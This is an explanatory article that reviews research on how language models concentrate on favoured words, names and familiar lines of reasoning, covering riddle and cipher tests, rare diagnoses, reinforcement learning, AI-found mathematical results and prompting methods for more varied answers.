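In all the comparisons with people, many people's responses to a short creative writing task are collectively more varied than the answers a current chatbot gives when it gets the same request many times. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure, and if some of the human writers used AI, the difference would probably look smaller than it is.

These comparisons rarely identify the most common answer among people and among models, so they usually cannot distinguish amplification from displacement. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend comparing the top answer's share among people with its share among models, which for metaphors about time would mean asking a few hundred supervised writers. The human baselines also come almost entirely from creative tasks. People explaining why a war began can draw on facts and familiar accounts, so their explanations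 may be much more alike than their stories. A model's stories could therefore be much less varied than people's, while its explanations are nearly as varied as theirs.

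## Whether the words models favour are the ones people use most

If models simply inherit the common choices in human writing, the word a model uses most should also be the word people use most. This is easiest to check with short answers, because researchers can count identical words without needing a similarity score.

### One-word answers from 105 models

For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 requests to 105 models from more than twenty developers between July and October 2026. Ninety-five of the requests took the form "Name a tree", and the other was "Pick a word". Each model had to reply with one word and normally got each request eight times, at a requested temperature of 1.0.

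Parikh scored each model by comparing its answers with the pooled answers of all the others. An answer that makes up a share p of the pool scores −log₂ p bits, so an answer that makes up half the pool scores 1 and one that makes up a quarter scores 2. A small correction prevents infinite scores for answers that no other model gave. Average scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 for Phi-4. American frontier models averaged 1.54.

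In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. "Hammer" was 95% of the answers for tools, and "carrot" was 92% of those for vegetables. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. When models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". "Oak" led the answers for trees just as strongly when models could reply at any length, so the one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement. Default settings explain some of it, since turning reasoning off in the 25 models that allow it raised their average score from 1.54 to 2.10 bits.

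### Frequent words and first thoughts

The models' favourite answers are mostly not the most frequent words. Parikh looked up every answer in a frequency list compiled from several large bodies of text. The models' top answer was also the most frequent word among the answers they gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot" but made up only 4 of 828 answers, and "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Choosing among the same answers in proportion to their frequency would give the favourites an average share of 12%, but their actual share was 63%. Frequency has a weak influence, with an average correlation of 0.30 between a word's frequency and how often models gave it.

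This rules out the idea that models answer according to raw word counts, but those counts are a poor guide to what people would answer. People write "potato" in recipes without offering it as an example of a vegetable. Parikh therefore also used a published set of human answers, in which American undergraduates around 2004 listed members of categories. The students' first answers cover 20 of the census categories. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

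| Category | Answer | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 95% | 31% |
| Occupation | doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Fruit | orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

"Oak" looks like amplification, since it was probably the students' most common answer too. "Doctor" is close to proportional reproduction. The models almost never gave "orange" or "tomato", which were second choices among the students, as would happen if the models amplified the first choices. The answers for countries are a clear case of displacement, but this has little to do with training text, because the students named their own country and a model doesn't have one.

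Parikh had every student answer for 14 categories and compared the models' favourites with the students' directly, giving each model one vote. The top answers matched in only 5 categories. By that count, displacement is more common than amplification, though it is usually mild, because 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had given. The count may also overstate displacement, because students who are about to write a long list may start it differently from someone who has to give a single example, and students in 2004 are a narrow sample of the people who write on the web.

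### Elara and Elias

Names in fiction are stronger examples. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, most of them built around five supplied images or words. When the models had no special instructions about names, "Elara" made up 18.0% of the named characters in English and "Tiber" 12.3%. Jacob, the most popular name in the American birth records they used, made up 0.7%. None of the models' five most common English names was among the 100 most popular in those records.

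The records end in 2008, so they miss names that have become fashionable since. "Tiber" was also common in only one model family, Google's Gemma, which had three versions in the sample. But newer records are unlikely to show many parents choosing "Elara". In French, by contrast, the models' most common name, "Leo", was also the most common among parents. It made up 16.6% of the models' characters and 0.7% of births in 2020, so the models chose it about 24 times as often as parents did.

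Novelists don't choose names as parents do, so fiction is a fairer comparison. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno asked four models for a story, 20,000 times in total, without giving a premise. One of the models was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, whose training data is public. The table shows how many times each word appears per million words.

| Word | Olmo 3's stories | Published novels | Fiction in its web data | Fiction in its post-training data |
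|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Elias | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 53 |
| Mara | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 22 |

A short story repeats its hero's name every few lines, which inflates the rates in the first column. Counting the stories that contain each word avoids this. "Elara" appeared in 13.1% of the four models' stories, but in only 3 of 272,600 human stories from Reddit. The Reddit writers were responding to premises, which could explain why few of them wrote about lighthouses but is unlikely to explain why so few used the name "Elara".

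The four models used names and settings from a shared set but differed in which they used most. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used "Elias" most and GPT-5.4 Mini used "Mara" most. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely used any of the three names but wrote about lighthouses more than the others did.

The table suggests that post-training is the more likely source of Olmo 3's "Elara", because the name is 90 times as frequent in the post-training fiction as in the web fiction. Other chatbots wrote many of Olmo 3's tuning examples, so it may have picked up the name from them. But Olmo 3 used the name about 60 times as often as its post-training fiction did, so copying the name's overall frequency in that fiction can't fully explain how often the model used it.

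Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of 11 words that models favour in about 4% of the 78,958 post-training stories. The share was 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. These figures overstate how many stories resemble the models' own, because the 11 words include "mayor" and "baker", which are ordinary in human fiction. Many of the other stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training a model to avoid such material leaves it with the blander stories, but they did not test this.

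Models don't seem to turn to common human names when their favourites are ruled out, either. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model to avoid its 20 most frequent names, "Hemlock" and "Fitzwilliam" became new favourites in Gemma. Across all the models, the share of English characters whose names appear in the birth records fell from 52% to 20%. But a list of forbidden names may itself suggest that the user wants unusual ones.

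### "Delve" and the vocabulary of science

The best-known examples of overused words come from scientific papers. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. "Delve" appeared in 0.5% of articles in 2021, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. "Underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025 and was still rising. Of the 80 terms they tracked, 30 became less common in 2025.

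Some common words now appear less often in papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 14,484 words in 2.5 million papers, 796 surged after 2022 and 199 declined, including "good", "show", "happen" and "kind". If chatbots amplified the most common human wording, plain words like these should have become more frequent.

"Delve" never became the usual word for anything, so its rise is not displacement in the strict sense. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that its use in engineering abstracts rose from 0.7 to 8.1 per million words, which still makes it a rare word. The vocabulary studies show a shift of probability from common words toward rarer ones. They also measure published papers, in which authors may have kept, changed or deleted a chatbot's suggestions.

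In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts for about 10,000 papers from summaries. They identified 21 words that it overused and that had also spiked in real abstracts. These words were far rarer in earlier scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia, so imitation of the training text probably doesn't explain the overuse. Juzek and Ward also found no support for the popular theory that "delve" came from human raters in countries such as Nigeria, where it is supposedly more common. They tested this on samples of different varieties of English, though most of the samples had only about a million words.

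They also measured how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were very slightly less predictable than human ones to the base version, but considerably more predictable to the tuned chat version, even though ChatGPT comes from a different company. This fits poorly with the theory of typicality bias, which says that raters push models toward text to which base models already assign a high probability.

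### A small preference among raters

Juzek and Ward later had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same 9,853 abstracts (*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2025). "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base version's output and 124.9 times in the tuned version's. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by chatbots, 28 were more common in the tuned version's output. The tuned version had gone through both instruction tuning and preference optimisation, so the comparison can't show which caused the increases.

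To test whether raters like such words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Participants chose between two abstracts for the same paper, one with many more of the words that tuning had made common. After the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the rest favoured the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices. This preference is slight, and the experiment didn't test "delve" and other notorious words directly because the researchers had removed abstracts containing them. Participants chose abstracts with "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time.

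Post-training doesn't automatically produce every such habit. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted uses of a Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction. Human writers in its sample used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, while commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. But 10 of 12 open models, including versions after instruction tuning and preference optimisation, used it less than 0.5 times. The habit must depend on something more specific than post-training in general, such as the examples or rewards a developer uses.

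The decline of "delve" fits this too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, tracked 11 typical chatbot words whose use had more than doubled by 2024. By 2026, seven were used less than before ChatGPT. Authors may have learned to delete them, or newer models may have stopped producing them. If the models changed, the older human text in their training data is unlikely to be the reason, because it stays much the same from one generation of models to the next.

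### How a rare word becomes a favourite

Sharpening alone can't explain why a model favours a word that people rarely use, because it doesn't change the order of the model's preferences. The word may already have been the most common choice in one kind of text, such as quiz answers, or later training may have raised its rank.

Parikh found signs of both. The comparison covered the 105 models' most popular answers in each category, usually about six. Among these, base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Instruction tuning did not raise that share. So in everyday categories, the favourite often comes from pretraining, even when it isn't the most frequent word.

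The base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word. After instruction tuning, the model chose it more often than any other word, 14% of the time, and later training stages reduced that to 2%. Only 395 of the 2.15 million tuning examples contain the word. In some of them, a simulated tool returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often. These examples could have taught the model to favour the word, but nobody has retrained the model without them to check.

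Rewards can also promote a rare word, even when raters prefer it only slightly. Suppose a model names a heroine Emma 1% of the time and Elara 0.01% of the time. To make Elara ten times as likely as Emma, training has to multiply the ratio between them by 1,000. With a KL penalty of β, the target distribution reaches that ratio when Elara's reward is higher by β ln 1,000. At β = 0.1, this corresponds to 67% of raters preferring the story with Elara. At β = 0.01, it corresponds to 51.7%, a smaller majority than the 52.4% in Juzek and Ward's experiment. That experiment compared whole abstracts full of favoured words, though, so the preference for any single word is probably weaker.

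After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins 175% more often, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average other response. The mentions also spread to responses that did not use the personality, through what The Decoder describes as a feedback loop in training.

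## Whether models are bound to familiar explanations and lines of reasoning

Overusing a word rarely makes a model's answer wrong, but relying on a familiar line of reasoning can. Researchers test for this with familiar problems altered so that the usual answer is wrong, and models have often given that answer anyway. Yet in 2026 models solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for years. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests mostly score a model's first answer, whereas a model working on a proof can make many attempts and keep one that passes a check.

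### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding a shift of 2 is no harder than decoding a shift of 3, but some shifts are much more common in writing. People on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the simplest example. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) confirmed that these three are the most common in a large sample of web text, then tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts.

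GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half correctly with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. Other pairs of tasks showed the same pattern.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word from the letters of other words | first letters, 76% | second letters, 3% |
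| Translate into a play language | Pig Latin, 39% | an invented variant, 13% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order, 80% | reverse order, 32% |
| Apply a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit, 33% | 7x/5 + 31, 0% |

The web mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order. This fits the idea that frequency affects accuracy, although reverse alphabetical order might also be harder in itself, as it probably is for people. Frequency doesn't explain everything, because a shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web sample, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

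The content of the hidden sentence also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a shuffled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | code) ∝ P(code | sentence) × P(sentence).

Suppose a model has only partly learned a cipher, so that the coded text seems to fit the correct but odd sentence nine times as well as an ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is 20 times as likely in general, the model will choose it, because 20 is greater than 9. For a model that has fully learned the cipher, only the correct sentence fits, so the odd wording no longer matters. On this account, the pull toward common text is strongest where a model is unsure. Favoring common text is a reasonable way to guess, much like filling in a smudged word with a likely one, but it gives wrong answers when the unlikely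 sentence is the right one.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. o1 was right 99.9% of the time when spelling words from second letters, compared with 100% for first letters. A gap reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter. The likelihood of the hidden sentence still had a substantial effect, with an accuracy of 47% on the least likely sentences and 92% on the most likely. GPT-4 and o1 are long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison suggests that reasoning reduces the effect without removing it.

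### A riddle without its trick

In a well-known riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch only three fish, yet each of them gets one. This is possible because there are only three people, a grandfather, his son and his grandson, and the man in the middle is both a father and a son. If they catch four fish instead and each person still gets one, there must be four people, two fathers and their two sons. The familiar answer is then wrong, because three people with one fish each would leave one fish over.

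Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 pairs like this by changing a few words in existing riddles. They asked nine models each riddle ten times per model, and had 100 people each answer six riddles on paper. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models and for people.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
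| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models applied a trick that the riddle didn't need. To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. When a model's recitation of a riddle was one standard deviation more accurate, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This links the errors to familiar text more directly than the overall scores do.

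Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on both versions, so not all language models fail this way. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the scores are evidence about quick answers.

A model might also treat an altered riddle as a typing error and answer the version that the user probably meant. Some altered riddles are strange as real questions, such as one that asks how a girl is using a book when she is reading it. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this explanation on school-level problems with changed conditions. Even the best models it tested, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, often saw their performance fall by more than 60% on the changed problems. Telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and to answer them exactly as written helped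 somewhat, but it fell far short of fixing the failure and generally lowered performance on the unchanged versions. Suspected typing errors therefore seem to explain only a small part of the failure.

Other collections of altered puzzles give similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changed 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers. The best of the 11 models it tested were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, where they often gave the stock solution. Prompting the models to reason carefully helped, but they still did worse on the variants. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) simplified 97 famous puzzles until common sense was enough to solve them, and every model it tested did better on the originals. That result is hard to attribute to a lack of ability, because the altered puzzles were easier.

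The newest models do well on SimpleBench, a broader test of common sense. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions, and Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes the questions as requiring an understanding of space, time or social cues. On an older version of SimpleBench's own page, nine people averaged 83.7%, and the best model, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. A more recent copy of the leaderboard by Tabbit shows Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The nine people answered only 25 questions each, so their average has a margin of error of about five points, and the models and people are roughly level. These scores don't show whether the newest models have stopped giving stock answers to altered riddles, because SimpleBench covers a wider range of reasoning.

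People also rely on familiar patterns. In *The Riddle Riddle*, they often took the original riddles literally and missed the trick, the opposite bias from most of the models. People and models may be more alike on everyday reasoning questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people were more often right on questions where 42 open models more strongly favoured the correct answer. People's accuracy was five percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in a model's preference. Adjusting for how common the wording was barely changed this result, so word frequency does not explain why people and models did worse on some of the same questions.

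### Rare diagnoses

A diagnosis explains a patient's symptoms, and favouring a common disease is often correct. If one disease is 100 times as common as another, and the symptoms are ten times as likely with the rare one, the common disease is still ten times as likely to be the cause. A model makes a mistake only if it favours the common disease more strongly than these odds justify.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested models on 2,000 records of patients with confirmed diagnoses, most of them rare diseases. Each model received a list of the patient's symptoms and signs and ranked five possible diseases. Eight small open models ranked the right disease first in roughly 40% of cases when the disease affected at least one person in 100,000. When the disease was rarer, none of them did so in more than 4.6% of cases. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right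 in 18.6% of these rarer cases, or 22.4% when it reasoned before answering.

Some of these errors may be sensible guesses, because a clinic patient with the same symptoms as one of these ultra-rare cases might well be more likely to have another disease. But a simple program that compares symptoms with reference profiles of diseases was right in 25.6% of the ultra-rare cases, far more often than the small models, although its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be due to chance. The symptoms alone were therefore enough to identify many diseases that the small models missed.

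The records don't establish that the models failed because little has been written about ultra-rare diseases. Among diseases that appeared equally often in text, the gap in accuracy was essentially the same, though there were too few matched pairs to rule out an effect of text frequency. A few diseases with many patients also had a large influence on the results. When every disease counted equally, the gap shrank to a factor of two to six.

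Models miss rare diseases partly because of how they rank the diseases that fit the symptoms. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) found that the records of 145 patients usually contained relevant signs of the rare disease even when open models left it out of their top ten. The paper attributes most of these failures to models ranking other conditions higher. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* found that four models diagnosed a common lung disease much more accurately than a rare disease, and that extra clinical information helped mainly with the rare one. Bayes' rule predicts this, since an unlikely explanation needs more evidence. But the study tested only one disease of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of other differences between the two diseases.

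Simple associations in text can account for a surprising amount of success on medical exams. *Counting Clues* (2025) chose diagnoses by counting how often each one appeared in a body of text alongside the clues in a question. This method was about as accurate on diagnostic questions as language models trained on the same text. But the two methods succeeded on different questions, and combining them improved accuracy, so the models were not just counting.

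*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions written to exploit associations like these. One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes a blood-thinning drug, a familiar cause of bleeding in the brain. Such a bleed is impossible in this patient, but GPT-4o's answer treated it as likely enough to act on. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% of the questions right, while five doctors averaged 66%. The questions are deliberately misleading, so the scores do not show how often models make such mistakes with ordinary patients. The newest model tested dates from January 2025.

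Giving a model outside information can make up for how rarely it saw something in training. According to *AI agents in clinical practice*, DeepRare, a system that searches medical guidelines and genetic databases, correctly diagnosed 70.6% of 3,604 patients. That figure can't be compared fairly with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 22.4%, because the patients were different and DeepRare can also use their genetic data. But it does suggest that a system built on a language model can exceed the low accuracy seen with symptoms alone.

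### New research ideas

In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), expert reviewers rated research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel and slightly less feasible than ideas that researchers in language technology wrote on the same topics. The reviewers did not know which ideas came from the model. This result complicates the idea that a model that favours familiar explanations would propose unoriginal research.

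Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct. A single researcher who asks for an idea may get one that seems original, but thousands who ask the same question would share a small stock of them. The exact number of distinct ideas depends on a cosine similarity threshold, and there is no comparable figure for people because each person wrote only one idea. The reviewers also saw only the model's best ideas, as ranked by a program, so their ratings do not apply to the first idea it suggests.

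In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either a model or a person, and reviewers rated the finished projects. Ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, which eliminated the model's earlier lead. Models can thus propose ideas that experts find unfamiliar, but people may have had good reason not to pursue those ideas.

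### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has made models much better at math and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches new lines of reasoning or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training by a measure called pass@k. This is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

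pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The trained models usually did better with one attempt, but with many attempts each, the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce all the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that after training the models could no longer produce some of the base models' correct solutions.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of a set of problems are easy and half are hard. The base model succeeds in 20% of attempts on an easy problem and 1% on a hard one. Training raises the success rate on easy problems to 95% but lowers it to zero on hard ones.

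| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

With enough attempts, the base model outperforms the version trained further, because the further training removed the rare solutions to the hard problems. This is consistent with the loss of varied correct solutions in Olmo 3.

However, pass@k can make a base model look more capable than it is, because it counts a lucky guess as a solution even when the reasoning is wrong. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. This is less of a concern in programming, because a guess is unlikely to pass a good set of tests.

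*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) largely accepts the finding about standard training and offers an explanation. The training rewards correct answers among the model's own attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves, which are the ones that most need a new approach. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can extend the range of problems the model can solve.

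The order of training problems might matter because a base model can be capable of every step in a solution yet almost never get them all right in one attempt. If a problem takes three independent steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training on simpler problems first raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the model solves the hard problem 12.5% of the time, which is often enough for further training to reinforce the complete solution.

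*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reported such an extension after longer training on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts the researchers allowed. This is evidence against the broad claim that reinforcement learning can only select from what a base model already does, but it does not contradict the results of Yue and colleagues, who tested particular models and training methods.

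The phrase "beyond the base model" also has no sharp boundary. Under pure sampling, a base model gives a nonzero probability to every possible text, including every correct proof. A solution with a probability of one in a million looks absent after 256 attempts but would almost certainly appear in ten million. The practical question is whether training can make a useful but rare line of reasoning likely enough for someone to find it, and standard training sometimes makes such reasoning even rarer.

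### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can reach conclusions experts did not expect. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Researchers knew faster methods, but under the hypothesis no method could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of n.

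According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the model found a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). The exponent is n divided by a number that keeps growing, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, though very slowly. With natural logarithms and no extra constants, the divisor is only about 3.7 for a million variables and 15 for 10^100. The result overturns the theory but does not make large puzzles easy to solve.

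Many published papers assume the hypothesis is true, so a model that could only repeat the dominant view in its training text would not have refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of another refutation on October 16 without human input. The two results rule out the strongest version of the claim that models are bound to familiar conclusions.

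They are weaker evidence that models use unfamiliar methods, because a surprising theorem can follow from known techniques that nobody had combined in the right way.

The size of an improvement can be indirect evidence of whether a method is new. One example is the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. Human researchers reduced it only from about 2.376 to 2.371 between 1990 and 2024. A November post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Google DeepMind brought it below 2.37117 in August 2026, and that OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. DeepMind's small gain is what one might expect from refining an existing method, but OpenAI's is so large that it probably required a substantially different approach. Confirming this would require comparing OpenAI's proof with earlier ones.

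### Record curves from a known technique

Experts on elliptic curves have commented directly on whether AI brought a new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. A curve of rank at least 28 set the record in 2006, and one of rank at least 29 broke it in 2024.

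The research organisation Epoch AI made finding an elliptic curve of rank at least 30 one of its challenges for AI. In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI hopes that an AI would solve the problem through a useful new idea. Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, found such a curve in August 2026 and soon reached rank 31. Bischoff notes in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed only days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years.

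According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new record curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies developed in 2006, not from the hoped-for new idea. Elkies had found a geometric surface that yields high-ranking curves when sliced in the right way. By November the record had reached at least 32. One participant estimated that the searchers had gone through about 10^19 curves, and only three of those had a rank that high. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three, said that settling whether ranks have a limit seems to need "some kind of genuine new idea".

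The search was not entirely mechanical. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took a leading part in it, found several other surfaces that yield high-rank curves, when for decades Elkies's surface had been the only useful one. Still, the case shows why solving a problem does not prove that the solution required a new way of thinking. Epoch AI chose the problem partly because earlier progress had been so slow, but a familiar method was enough once AI helped people apply it on a much larger scale.

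### First answers and checked searches

A model that strongly favours common answers can still find a very uncommon one if it makes enough attempts and there is a reliable way to check them. Suppose it makes the same familiar mistake in 30% of its attempts at a proof and produces a correct proof once in 10,000. With enough attempts, it can still produce a correct proof, and the check can identify it.

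| Procedure | Chance of ending with the correct proof |
|---|---|
| Take one answer | 0.01% |
| Make 100,000 attempts and take the most common answer | almost 0% |
| Make 100,000 attempts and keep one that passes a reliable check | 99.995% |

The model's preferences are the same in every row. A majority vote favours the familiar mistake, while a check does not depend on how common an answer is. A model could therefore help to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis even if, in September, it would have told an ordinary user, accurately, that most researchers believed the hypothesis.

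In practice, a search is usually guided, since models can build on partial results and training can raise the probability of useful steps, as in the three-step example. But the search can retain some bias toward familiar approaches. The elliptic curves show that such a search can be very productive while sticking to a known technique.

Most explanations and arguments cannot be checked as reliably as a proof. If a user asks why a war began, a model can generate a thousand explanations, and a historian can test some of their claims against documents. But no program can confirm that one explanation gives each cause its proper weight. If another language model chooses the best explanation, it may select the one that appears most often in its training text.

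## Whether the uncommon answers can be recovered

A reader who gets the usual explanation of a war can ask the chatbot for a different one. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the right prompt reliably brings out less common answers, the model still contains them but doesn't give them by default. If no prompt does, training has in practice erased them, and bringing them back would take more training. Even when a prompt can recover an answer, that doesn't help people who read only the first reply.

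### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, for example, instead of one, and for the probability of each. The paper treats a collapsed model as one that gives the most likely response to any prompt. Such a model repeats the same joke whenever it is asked for one, but would give five different jokes if asked for a list, since the most likely list doesn't repeat a joke. The paper argues that when the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most likely response comes close to the range of answers the model learned in pretraining.

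The researchers tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For each task, they used 100 prompts and collected 30 answers to each prompt. The table gives the average diversity score as a percentage, where diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between answers.

| Prompt asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
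|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking a model for five answers with their probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved most of that gain (66% for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes). When people rated the variety in pairs of texts from 1 to 4, the pattern for jokes was similar, with averages of 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, a list barely raised the rating, from 2.74 to 2.76, and adding probabilities raised it modestly to 3.06.

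Asking for a list would raise the diversity score even for a completely collapsed model. Suppose a model returns the same five jokes whenever someone asks for five. Thirty answers would then be six copies of the same list, yet 83% of pairs of answers would differ. Each user would get more variety, but every user would get the same five jokes.

### Lists with and without probabilities

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, which adds up the quality scores of only the distinct answers and divides the total by the best possible score. The table shows the results for 200 answers to each open-ended request, such as one for a funny joke.

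| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| List all possible answers | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| The same, with probabilities | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 17.5% | 25.5% |

Asking for probabilities did no better than asking for all the answers, and for GPT-4o it did clearly worse. The comparison covers only two models, and it doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because those were based on embeddings, which don't measure quality.

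Asking for a list recovers uncommon answers best when the answers are facts. On questions such as naming a country in North America, nearly all of the 18 open models that Liu and colleagues studied eventually listed more than 90% of the valid answers. They gave far fewer when they answered one at a time, so they had already learned the less common answers.

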